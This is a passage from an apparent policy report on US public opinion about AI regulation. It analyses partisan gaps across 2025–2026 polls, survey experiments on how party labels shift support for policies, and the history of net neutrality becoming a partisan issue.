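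Most voters in both parties seem to want stricter AI rules, though support is higher among Democrats. In an October poll of 4,506 adults, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The same month, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) published a telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, a closely divided state, in which 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI rather than let companies regulate themselves. In a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 adults, 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said the government was doing too little, as did 73% of people who use AI every day, according to Millman (2026) in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*.

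*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a June and July survey of 1,320 adults that also let people say the government had done too much to regulate AI. Among Republicans, 58% answered "too little", 31% "about the right amount" and 9% "too much". Among Democrats, the figures were 80%, 12% and 8%. Because so few people in either party think AI is overregulated, voter support for deregulation depends on Republicans who are content with things as they are. Allowing for sampling error, the gap between the parties on "too little" could be anywhere from about 15 to 29 points.

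Fox News found in May that 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Among voters over 65, 84% called it urgent, compared with 69% of those under 30. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters whose published results name no sponsor, asked whether people put safety or innovation first. Republicans and Democrats were 7 points apart, about the same as on Fox's question about protecting the public.

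| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation should put the public before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 | Fox News, May |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI*, September |
| Government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release | 76% | 64% | 12 | AI Policy Institute, June |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% | 12 | YouGov, July |
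| Government is doing too little to regulate AI | 86% | 68% | 18 | Millman, October |
| Government should regulate AI more strictly | 80% | 61% | 19 | Reuters, October |
| Government, not companies, should do more to regulate AI (Georgia) | 82% | 61% | 21 | Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July |
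| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow, September |

The Vanderbilt University poll of March 2026, in which Republicans were 5 points keener on regulation than Democrats, is an outlier.

Data centres divide the parties at least as much as AI rules do. In the October Reuters poll, 69% of Democratic voters and 43% of Republicans wanted limits on building them. Republican views may be changing quickly, though. Between the spring and summer waves of the Annenberg survey, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats.

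### How opinion has changed since 2021

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but the gap has closed. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025.

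Three-quarters of the rise among Democrats had happened by 2023, while Biden was president, so it can't have been mainly a reaction to Trump. The fall among Republicans is easier to link to Trump's return and his enthusiasm for AI, but Pew's figures don't show why people changed their minds.

Democrats may since have become the more worried party. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The gap was only 5 points in the Annenberg survey that summer, in which 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be negative. Opinion may have moved between the two polls, or the different questions may have drawn different answers. Repeating Pew's question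 would show whether opinion has changed.

The trend in the party gap on regulation is even less clear. Among local officials, the gap had narrowed to 16 points by 2023. In an April 2025 national poll by political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought the government should strictly regulate AI. That 12-point gap is smaller than the gap of about 20 points in the 2026 polls, but the surveys asked different groups different questions. The Annenberg survey asked mostly the same people the same question twice in 2026. The gap was 24 points in February and March and 22 in June and July, so there was no sign that voters were moving apart, at least before the autumn campaign.

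Massachusetts researchers (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) found that party had no significant effect on support for strict AI regulation once they accounted for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. They concluded that Democrats and Republicans were "of one mind", although they had expected a partisan divide because the parties generally disagree about regulating business.

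I would be wrong to read that as zero disagreement.

The finding is weaker than it sounds because it compares Democrats and Republicans who have the same ideology. Most Democrats are liberal and most Republicans are conservative, so accounting for ideology removes much of what ordinarily separates the parties. A candidate seeking Republican votes would still face the original 12-point gap.

### Why the gap depends on the question

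The word "regulation" probably widens the gap, since Republicans tend to dislike regulation in general, but many evidently make an exception for AI. For *National AI Toplines* (2025), the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters what worried them more about regulating AI, and then asked the same about regulating business in general. The parties differed by at most 9 points on AI, but by 34 to 40 points on business.

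Describing a particular safeguard can narrow the gap further. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,228 people to choose between several approaches to regulation. One would require companies to meet safety and security standards and get a government board's approval before releasing an advanced model. According to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 74% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans favoured this. Only 7% of all respondents wanted no regulation of developers, and 20% were unsure. The Program for Public Consultation found a gap of only 3 points on testing AI programs before use among people who had read arguments on both sides.

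The partisan gap also depends on which harm a question mentions. In the October ABC poll, majorities of both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Sixty-eight percent of Democrats and 55% of Republicans saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions. The gap was 16 points on human extinction (40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk) and 30 points on economic inequality. A bill to prevent hacking would therefore start with less partisan disagreement among voters than one to reduce inequality.

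In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) compared the views of 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans on a related subject, moderating what AI systems produce. They asked about four reasons for adjusting a system's output: making it accurate, making it safe, reducing bias, and portraying the world as it ought to be. Accuracy and safety were the most popular in both countries, and Americans supported all four more than Germans did.

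The researchers expected Republicans to accept moderation for safety but oppose it when it seemed ideological, such as moderation to reduce bias. In Germany, where the subject is less partisan, they expected only Green Party supporters to stand out. Their summary of the results focuses more on ideology than on party. They found that ideology had more influence in America than in Germany on whether people wanted AI to portray an ideal world. The results fit the complaint that Biden's officials made AI safety more divisive by combining it with social goals, although moderating a chatbot's answers is different from testing whether a model is dangerous.

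The usual pattern reverses on the question of who should regulate. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center. More Democrats than Republicans trusted the European Union to do so, by 54% to 33%. Trump was two months into his second term, and the answers probably reflected opinions of him as well as of federal agencies. In a Fox News poll in early 2026, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, much the same as in 2023. Democrats may have lost faith over that period while Republicans gained it, leaving the total steady.

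A Democrat who wants strict rules may hesitate to let Trump's appointees enforce them. But people who distrust the government can still want it to regulate companies they distrust more. In the University of Southern California survey, 59% of adults did not trust the national government at all to act in society's interest on data centres, and 71% said the same of big technology companies.

Questions about Trump himself divide the parties more sharply. In *Trump and AI*, 40% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approved of his AI policy. But many of his supporters either don't know his position on AI or don't share it. Among Republicans, 77% approved of his performance as president, but 42% were unsure about his AI policy. And while 73% of Republicans wanted safety to come first, only 28% thought he put it first.

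### The AI Safety Institute

The January 2025 poll by the AI Policy Institute also asked whether Congress should authorize the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up. Support was 63% among Democrats and 48% among Republicans, a gap of 15 points. The two parties had shown equal support for mandatory safety requirements, which the institute might help to carry out.

The agency's name and its association with Biden may have put Republicans off. They probably weren't objecting only to a larger government, because 74% of them had accepted a government board with the power to approve models, a bigger intervention than authorizing an existing institute.

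But the two questions differed in more than the label. People chose the safety requirements from several options, one of which was not to regulate developers, and that makes a middle course look attractive. The question about the institute concerned a single measure. Many people in both parties were unsure about it, and some Republicans may have been unwilling to endorse an agency they had never heard of. To measure the label's effect, a pollster would have to describe the same agency to two random groups and name it to only one of them.

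### What the polls can't show

Some poll sponsors have an interest in the results. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for AI safety measures, and Demand Progress criticizes technology companies. The University of Southern California's centre for climate journalism released its survey alongside a new podcast season on AI and data centres. News organizations benefit from striking results but have less reason to prefer a particular answer. Fox hires a Democratic and a Republican firm to run its polls together.

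Overall levels of support are similar across poll sponsors. In June 2026, 68% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents supported a formal review of advanced models, and 68% of Annenberg's respondents said the government had done too little. A sponsor with a stake in the result can still get a favorable one without falsifying anything, by choosing which question to ask.

*Agreement bias* is people's tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, particularly if they haven't thought about it before. It may inflate support when a survey asks whether people agree that the government should strictly regulate AI. It can't easily explain the Annenberg result, because that survey made people choose between "too little," "too much" and "about right." The weakness of that question is that the answers depend on current policy. If Congress passed a testing law, some people who now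 say "too little" would presumably switch to "about right" without changing their views.

Most people also know little about the details. In the summer Annenberg survey, 43% had heard a lot or a great deal about AI, while 24% had heard little or nothing. Only 1% were unsure whether the government had done too little. But when the spring survey asked whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI, 33% were unsure, 52% chose the federal government and 15% chose the states. The share choosing the states was 15% in each party. The fight over preemption therefore has no clear parallel among voters, many of whom have no opinion on it.

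The Annenberg researchers also measured how consistently people answered over four months. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for data centres, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. The answers are far from random but not firmly fixed, so a campaign could probably change some of them.

Large majorities may also matter little if voters care more about other things. When Reuters/Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 adults in August to name the country's most important problem, AI was not among the published answers, although some people may have counted it under jobs or "other". After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In the same research, respondents put AI companies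 and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries Democrats should crack down on.

The exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor can be consistent with Buchanan's 1%, because a voter can call many issues major and still vote mainly on the economy. The poll also suggests that AI matters more to Democratic voters. According to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called it a crucial or major factor. That 26-point gap is larger than the usual gap on regulation itself, so Republican politicians may hear less about AI from their supporters than Democratic politicians do, even though majorities of both parties' voters want more rules.

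### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. NBC News' *Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits* also found a near-tie in March, and ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) found a small Democratic lead in October.

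| Poll in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Neither | Both or about the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March | 19% | 20% | 33% | 24% |
| Balara (Fox News), April | 51% | 46% | No figure reported | No figure reported |
| Labow (AP-NORC), September | 23% | 21% | 39% | Nearly 2 in 10 |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | 26% | 19% | 49% | 6% |

Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* claimed in September that Democrats had a significant advantage. The ABC poll partly supports this, since its 7-point Democratic lead is larger than sampling error would normally produce. But Democrats also led by 8 points among registered voters in the race for the House and by 9 points among adults on handling the economy, so their lead on AI may have come from their general popularity that autumn. "Neither" was a more common answer on AI than on any of the other 12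 issues in the poll, including corruption, where 41% chose it.

Even some of the parties' own supporters distrust them on AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that in the AP-NORC poll, only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly 3 in 10 of each trusted neither. In Fox's April poll, where nearly everyone picked a party, 84% of Republicans chose their own. Many voters who trust neither party on AI would probably side with their own if they had to choose during a campaign.

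## How much does a party label change support for a policy?

In experiments on trade, taxes and other subjects, telling people which party supports or opposes a proposal has changed support for it by between zero and a little over 20 percentage points. In several of these experiments, the label lowered support among one side's voters more than it raised support among the other's. No published experiment appears to have put a party label on an AI safety rule, so any estimate for AI must be based on research on other subjects.

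### Following one's own party and rejecting the other

Ma and Miles (2025), in *Uncertain Signals*, ran a typical experiment. In March 2023 they told 964 Americans about an invented free trade agreement with Britain that Congress was supposedly about to vote on. They randomly assigned participants to seven groups. One group read nothing about the parties. Each of the other six also read a sentence saying that most Democrats in Congress, most Republicans, or most members of both parties supported or opposed the agreement.

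The group that reads nothing about the parties is essential for telling whether a label raises support or lowers it. The Cato Institute describes a simpler experiment, in which 195 students judged identical policies that researchers attributed to either Barack Obama or Donald Trump. Suppose that 70% of Republicans in such an experiment supported a policy attributed to Trump, and 50% supported the same policy attributed to Obama. The 20-point gap could come from Republicans following Trump, rejecting Obama, or both. If 68% of a third group of Republicans supported the policy with no president's name on it, 18 of the 20 points would come from rejecting Obama.

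Rejection matters most for a policy that people associate with the other party. If a testing bill looks Democratic, the label can't add much support among Democrats, because about three-quarters of them already like the idea. The bill has more to lose among Republicans, who learn that the other side supports it. If Trump also opposes the bill, following their own leader gives Republicans a second reason to turn against it.

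### Does the label outweigh the contents?

Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003) has the most pessimistic result, and one of the best known. Cohen showed liberal and conservative students either a generous or a strict welfare plan. Without party information, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party backed the plan, both groups sided with their own party, whatever the plan contained. The students still believed they had judged it on its contents. If AI policy worked the same way, Republicans would accept a strict licensing law from Trump and reject a mild reporting rule from a Democrat.

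John Bullock (2011) reported much less worrying results in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*. In two experiments, he gave people a fair amount of information about changes to health care policy. Their opinions depended on what the changes were at least as much as on which party's politicians supported them, and the party labels didn't stop them from thinking about the policy. Most people know far less about any AI bill than Bullock's participants knew about the health care changes, so these results may not apply to AI policy.

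Labels may also become more powerful as politicians move apart. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, gave people strong or weak arguments about oil drilling and about the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who arrived as children. Participants usually sided with the stronger argument unless they had read that the parties were far apart. Those who had read this sided with their own party even if the other side had the better argument, and they became more confident in their opinions. On this evidence, a good argument for AI testing would have persuaded more Republicans in 2023 than it does now.

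A larger experiment casts some doubt on that. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, 2023) tested 48 messages on 24 policy issues with 4,531 people. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message. The leaders' positions changed people's opinions, often by more than the messages did. But the messages were about as persuasive when participants learned that their leader disagreed as when they weren't told his position.

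Suppose, as an invented example, that a good argument adds 5 points to Republican support for testing and that Trump's opposition takes away 12. Tappin and colleagues' result implies that support among Republicans who hear both would fall by about 7 points. The earlier result implies that it might fall by the full 12, because the argument would stop working. The newer result probably deserves more weight because it covers many more issues, but it is not a direct replication. The earlier experiments set strong arguments against weak ones and told people how divided the parties were in general.

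### Climate, Covid and nudges

In experiments by Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018), Democrats and Republicans both supported the same climate policy more when their own party proposed it.

*Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies across countries* (Alexandra Flores and colleagues, 2022) found a similar reaction outside the United States, in a survey of 12,955 people in seven countries. Liberals and conservatives supported the same pandemic plan more when it came from politicians on their own side than when it came from the other side. Plans from non-partisan experts, or from politicians of both sides together, had broader support. The United States wasn't unusually polarized, so the reaction doesn't seem to depend on having only two large parties.

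Experts may not always be able to calm a dispute once it has become partisan. In *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes*, corrective information made people see vaccines as less harmful only when it came from a member of their own party. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. The Covid plans were new in 2020, but many people had heard their party's politicians talk about vaccines for years before researchers tried to correct them.

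A label can also affect how people judge a whole method of making policy. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, studied nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them, for instance by enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. Liberals thought better of nudges as a method when the example served a liberal goal or came from a Democratic administration, and conservatives did when the example was conservative. Without a political example, the two groups hardly differed. Pre-release testing of AI models can also serve several goals. If conservatives first hear of it as a way to remove bias, they may be less likely to support it as a way to keep weapons out of terrorists' hands.

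### What hostile labels did to a trade agreement

The experiment on the British trade agreement gives the clearest estimates of how people react to each kind of label. The ranges reflect only sampling uncertainty.

| What respondents read | Change in support for the agreement | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Their own party opposes it | −19 points | −30 to −8 |
| Both parties oppose it | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
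| The other party supports it | −13 points | −22 to −4 |
| The other party opposes it | −2 points | −10 to +6 |
| Their own party supports it | About 0 | −10 to +9 |
| Both parties support it | +6 points | −1 to +13 |

These figures come from Ma and Miles' regression table. Their text gives slightly different figures of 22, 15 and 10 points for the three hostile labels.

Only the hostile labels had a clear effect. That may be partly because about 80% of respondents supported the agreement, which left little room for a friendly label to raise support. But friendly labels also did not make people more likely to think the agreement would benefit them, their communities or the country, even though there was more room for an increase on those questions.

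In July 2023 Ma and Miles surveyed 974 people about three more proposals: a trade agreement with Japan, a tax cut for households earning less than $100,000, and an end to work permits for 14- and 15-year-olds. Hostile labels again reduced support for the trade agreement, but no label had a clear effect on the other two. The researchers suggest that trade makes people anxious because they can't tell who will lose from it, whereas people know whether their household earns less than $100,000. Respondents in this survey also always read about trade first, so they may have paid less attention to the other proposals.

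An AI testing law is more like the trade agreement, because hardly anyone can work out from the text whether the tests would find anything or whether the law would make their own software worse. But the work permits were also a regulation, and party labels had no clear effect on support for them. Ma and Miles think that's because people have moral views about child labour that don't depend on a party. Many people may have equally firm views about machines that nobody can control.

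The trade surveys have other weaknesses. Respondents were volunteers, and in the first survey, which Ma and Miles call a pilot, 64% were men and 65% had a college degree. Ma and Miles also combine Democrats and Republicans, so the 13-point reaction to the other party's support may be larger in one party than in the other.

Opinion on real trade agreements has changed in a way that fits these results. Ma and Miles point out that in 2017, 39% of Americans told pollsters that NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, had been bad for the country. Trump had spent a campaign attacking it. In 2020, 80% expected NAFTA's replacement to be good for the country and only 13% expected it to do harm. The two agreements are very similar, so a new name and a new sponsor seem to have helped, though the comparison is rough because the pollsters asked different questions.

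### Trump as the label

Trump has taken both liberal and conservative positions on many issues, so researchers can attribute either to him without lying. *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2019) did this and found that Republicans tended to move in whichever direction he had taken, including to the left. Those most likely to follow him were strong Republicans, people who approved of him, people who knew little about politics and, surprisingly, people who called themselves conservative. He could therefore probably persuade many Republicans to support AI testing, even though it would be a new rule.

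In November 2025, POLITICO and the polling company Public First tried to measure Trump's influence in dollars. They described two invented laws to thousands of people, varying only who endorsed each law. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump supporters willing to take tax hit for MAGA-endorsed policy, poll finds* (2025), the typical MAGA voter would reject a tax cut that Trump and other Republicans opposed, but would accept a tax rise that he endorsed. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* reports that the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra tax. Trump's opponents would give up about $33 a month in savings to oppose him.

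These prices are probably too high, because nobody had to pay them. The comparison between endorsers is more useful. On some measures, Trump's endorsement had more than twice the effect of one from other Republican lawmakers, and Democratic endorsements had little effect on his supporters. This is some evidence against the idea that Republicans reject a policy simply because Democrats like it. If the same holds for AI, a Democratic sponsor may hurt a testing bill among Trump's supporters much less than Trump's open opposition would.

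The best evidence that voters reject the other side comes from Democrats reacting to Trump. In October 2022, Blatte, Piccoli and Zachem described an invented Republican candidate for Congress to 1,346 people, varying his positions on taxes, health care and immigration, and whether Trump had endorsed him (*The Causal Effects of a Trump Endorsement on Voter Preferences*). The endorsement made Democrats 11 points less likely to vote for him. Republicans became 5 points more likely to vote for him, but that increase could easily be chance. A test of whether the two effects cancelled out was inconclusive.

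Policy mattered more than Trump's endorsement to the Republicans in this experiment. They were 16 points more likely to vote for a candidate with conventional Republican positions than for one with Democratic positions. Trump's endorsement raised their support for a candidate with Democratic positions by 11 points. Among Democrats, the endorsement reduced support by 14 points for a candidate who shared their positions.

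A later POLITICO poll found a similar imbalance in House races. Trump's endorsement made Kamala Harris voters 55% less likely to support a candidate and his own voters 22% more likely. Choosing a candidate differs from judging a policy, because an endorsed candidate might support Trump on everything else too. Still, if Trump made AI testing his own cause, some Democrats who now support it would probably stop.

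### The same regulator under two presidents

An AI testing law would need an agency to run the tests, and voters might trust its results less when the other party's president was in charge. Researchers found a useful real case at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under both Trump and Biden, the agency had used the same scientific evidence to defend spraying citrus crops with antibiotics against a plant disease. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell people that either administration supported the spraying.

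Among 5,566 participants, support for spraying was 26% lower when they read about the other party's administration. They also trusted the EPA's evaluation less and gave 15% more to an organization that opposed the spraying. On average, however, they were willing to pay as much as before for citrus products, so people who say they distrust a regulator may not change what they buy.

A registered follow-up, *Politics of Food*, shows participants a photograph of either Trump or Biden with the EPA head he appointed, then the same list of scientific arguments. A similar experiment could show whether Democrats would believe a safety test from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) while Trump is president, and whether Republicans would believe one under a Democratic president.

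### What researchers have tested on AI

Jacobson and colleagues noted that early AI policy had no established party cues, so for several years researchers had no strong party label to test. Later experiments have examined closely related questions but have not shown how much a party label changes support for a policy.

The largest study deliberately left out political parties. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement from an invented politician about AI, automation and the economy. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Both effects are smaller than those of the hostile labels on the trade agreement, though the topics and samples are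 too different for a close comparison.

The statements also made people's views of AI less polarized. The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who already thought well of AI, and the optimistic one on people who didn't. Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties looking for a divisive issue have little reason to pick AI. But the politicians in their study had no party, so participants had no opponent to reject. A speech by Trump or a leading Democrat might well make views more polarized.

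Other researchers expect the opposite. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. People's beliefs about whom AI will help and harm already matched their party preferences to some extent. The researchers concluded that politicians could easily exploit this, but they didn't test what would happen if one tried.

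In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) attached party labels to the misuse of AI rather than to a policy. Some of their 4,451 participants read about Democrats using AI to deceive voters, and others read about Republicans doing so. Neither party lost much popularity, even among its opponents. Across their experiments, reading about deceptive uses increased support for stricter AI regulation and for banning AI development. A party's deceptive use of AI may therefore increase support for regulation without doing the party much damage.

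The closest experiment on another technology concerns net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. *Preempting polarization* randomly varied the order in which 851 Republicans received information, to test whether people who first think about non-partisan information are less likely to adopt their party's view blindly. That would be useful to know for AI, but it is a different question from how many supporters a policy loses when it carries a party label.

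Two registered trials from 2026 won't answer that question either. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, planned to ask 600 to 800 people to think about their economic or cultural identity before giving their views on AI policy and dividing $100 among four organizations. The trial was due to finish on 1 November 2026. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people short economics videos about technology and jobs, then ask about AI regulation, among other things. Neither design includes a label showing which party supports a policy. There is also a candidate experiment on AI, but it varies politicians' positions, not the sponsor of a rule.

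A pollster could measure the effect of a party label directly and fairly cheaply by telling one group that Democrats proposed an AI testing bill, telling another that Republicans proposed it, and naming no party to a third. Each group would need about 375 Republicans for the poll to have a good chance of detecting a drop in Republican support from 64% to 54%. Most polls are too small to split this way, because a national sample of 1,000 includes only about 340 Republicans.

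### Hints from the wording of one poll

*AI Toplines* (2026), the full results of the AI Policy Institute's June poll, offers some non-experimental evidence. The institute asked 1,007 likely voters many questions about overseeing advanced AI, some of which mentioned who was behind a proposal.

| What the question asked about | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| A formal review before release, as opposed to light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% |
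| A formal review that White House officials were considering | 64% | 66% |
| Testing that the federal government was already doing with companies | 56% | 65% |
| A bill in Congress to require safety tests | 72% | 72% |
| A whistleblower bill with a Republican and a Democratic sponsor | 68% | 70% |

Democratic support for formal review was 12 points lower when the question mentioned the White House, while Republican support was 2 points higher. One would expect this if Democrats reject Trump's ideas more than Republicans follow them. But the wording could also explain some of the difference, because the first question made people choose between two approaches and the second asked whether they supported one. AIPI asked everyone every question, so the effect of the label can't be separated from the effect of the wording.

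In the same poll, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported authorizing CAISI by law. Republican support had been 48% in January 2025, when the office still had its old name and its link to Biden. As with NAFTA, support in one party rose sharply after the name and the president changed. However, the later question also explained that the office looks for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

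Party differences also reversed around the time Trump won. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracked opinion daily, found that Republicans became more supportive than Democrats of developing AI in December 2024 and stayed that way. This suggests that people may be keener on a powerful new technology when their own party controls the government, but the shift could have other causes, since many other things changed at about the same time, including Elon Musk's role.

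### An estimate for AI testing

It is still possible to get a rough idea of what a Democratic label would do to support for AI testing. In June 2026, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats preferred a formal review of advanced models. For a low estimate, take the 10 points that the trade agreement lost when respondents read that the other party supported it. For a high one, take the 22 points it lost when their own party opposed it. Both figures are from Ma and Miles' text. Republican support would fall to

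64 − 10 = 54% in the low case, and

64 − 22 = 42% in the high case.

If Democrats and independents didn't change their minds, the gap between the parties would grow from 12 points to 22 or 34. Republicans were about a third of the poll's respondents, so support among all voters would fall from 68% to about 65% or 61%. A senator who needed votes from the whole state could still fairly safely vote for testing. A Republican senator worried about a primary would have the support of a narrow majority of the party's voters in the low case, but only a minority in the high case.

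This is an extrapolation from trade to AI, and from volunteers to likely voters. The effects could also be smaller than the low case, since labels made no clear difference to support for the tax cut or the work permits. In the high case, Republican support could be anywhere from 34% to 56%, based on the range for own-party opposition in the table of trade results. In a real campaign, Republicans would probably hear both that Democrats support a bill and that their own leaders oppose it. The combined effect might be larger than either one alone, but there's no good reason to assume that it would equal the sum of the two.

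In the invented Senate vote, a Democratic label cuts each Republican's probability of supporting a testing bill by 25 percentage points. This assumed effect is slightly larger than the high case here, but it may be reasonable because senators, unlike voters, have to work with their party's leaders.

### What could make the effect smaller or larger

Party labels have less effect on people who already have a firm opinion on a policy. Opinions on AI are moderately stable, but most people know little about the technology. In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, only 24% knew that language models work by prediction. Barber and Pope found that people who knew little about politics were especially likely to follow Trump, so labels could change opinions a lot on the details of an AI bill. They would probably matter less for the general idea that companies should control their AI systems before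 releasing them, which nearly everyone supports.

The effect of salience is harder to predict. When people care about an issue, they have more reason to look past the label. In Ma and Miles' first survey, respondents who read a hostile label were about 10 points more likely to open further material on trade, and that material might have changed their minds again. But politicians also talk more about such issues, so voters hear more labels. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, more Americans had a reason to think about AI safety, but they also heard more from Trump about why he didn't want new rules.

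Republicans have received conflicting cues on AI. Trump has signed an order on voluntary testing but rejects new rules, while Hawley wants compulsory tests. Most experiments use a much simpler cue, one sentence saying that a party supports or opposes a policy. When Republican politicians disagree in public, their voters have more freedom to choose, so the effect of a party label on support for AI policy is likely to be smaller than the high estimate. The effect would be closer to that estimate if Trump campaigned consistently against testing.

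Voters also discount their party's position when they suspect its motives. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* found in three experiments that party endorsements had much less influence when people read that the party had taken its position because of lobbyists and campaign donors. Supporters of AI rules could use this against Republicans who take money from AI companies, and opponents could do the same to Democrats who take money from donors concerned about AI safety.

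Survey experiments can exaggerate a label's effect because every participant reads it, whereas many real voters never learn who sponsored a bill. They can also understate the effect because a real campaign lasts for months. If many Republicans already assume that AI regulation is a Democratic idea, the 64% who supported formal review in June did so despite that assumption, and an explicit label would reduce support by less than these experiments suggest.

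## What happened to other science and technology policies that became partisan?

A real policy can keep a party label for decades, far longer than the few minutes a label lasts in a survey experiment. Net neutrality, climate policy and the HPV vaccine all went through long political fights, with different results. Politicians took sides on net neutrality and climate policy before most voters did. The net neutrality rule was adopted and repealed as control of the White House changed, and climate laws came to depend on one party's votes. Use of the HPV vaccine spread slowly, with hardly any of the mandates its supporters had wanted.

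### Net neutrality

Net neutrality stops an internet provider such as Comcast from selling websites a "fast lane" to their users. In 2006 it had support on the left and the right. Pew Research Center (2006) described a coalition that included Google, Amazon, the progressive campaign group MoveOn and the Christian Coalition. Combs and Blades (2006), the president of the Christian Coalition and a founder of MoveOn, wrote a newspaper article backing a Senate bill sponsored by a Republican and a Democrat.

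Net neutrality gradually came to be labelled a Democratic policy. Every major Democratic presidential candidate had endorsed it by early 2007, according to an activist's post (Karr, 2007). The post, *Oppose Net Neutrality at Your Peril*, wrongly called opposing it a "political third rail". Twelve conservative groups began lobbying against net neutrality in 2008, according to Christianity Today's *Net Neutrality Divides Christian, Conservative Groups*. In 2010 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the internet, adopted a fairly weak version of the rule, with three Democrats voting for it and two Republicans against.

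In November 2014 President Obama asked the FCC to ban internet fast lanes. Republicans in Congress sent the agency a letter of protest. Ted Cruz called net neutrality "Obamacare for the Internet", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why net neutrality hasn't always been a partisan issue*.

Voters seem to have divided only after this. In a University of Delaware poll shortly before Obama's statement, 81% of people opposed fast lanes, with no significant difference between the parties. A year later, opposition had fallen to 71% and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to accept fast lanes, Newswise reported. Republicans accounted for much of the change. Paul Brewer, the polling centre's director, attributed the change to Obama's endorsement and Cruz's reply, according to Delaware Public Media's *UD poll finds large support for net neutrality*. Two polls can't prove that he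 was right, but the FCC's members had divided by party four years before the first poll.

Even in 2014, Republicans objected more to regulating internet providers than to net neutrality itself. In a poll that year, reported in HuffPost's *Americans Kind Of Support Net Neutrality*, only 6% of Republicans wanted more regulation of providers, compared with 31% of Democrats. Similarly, state legislators from the two parties were almost equally worried about the risks of AI in 2021 but disagreed about formal regulation.

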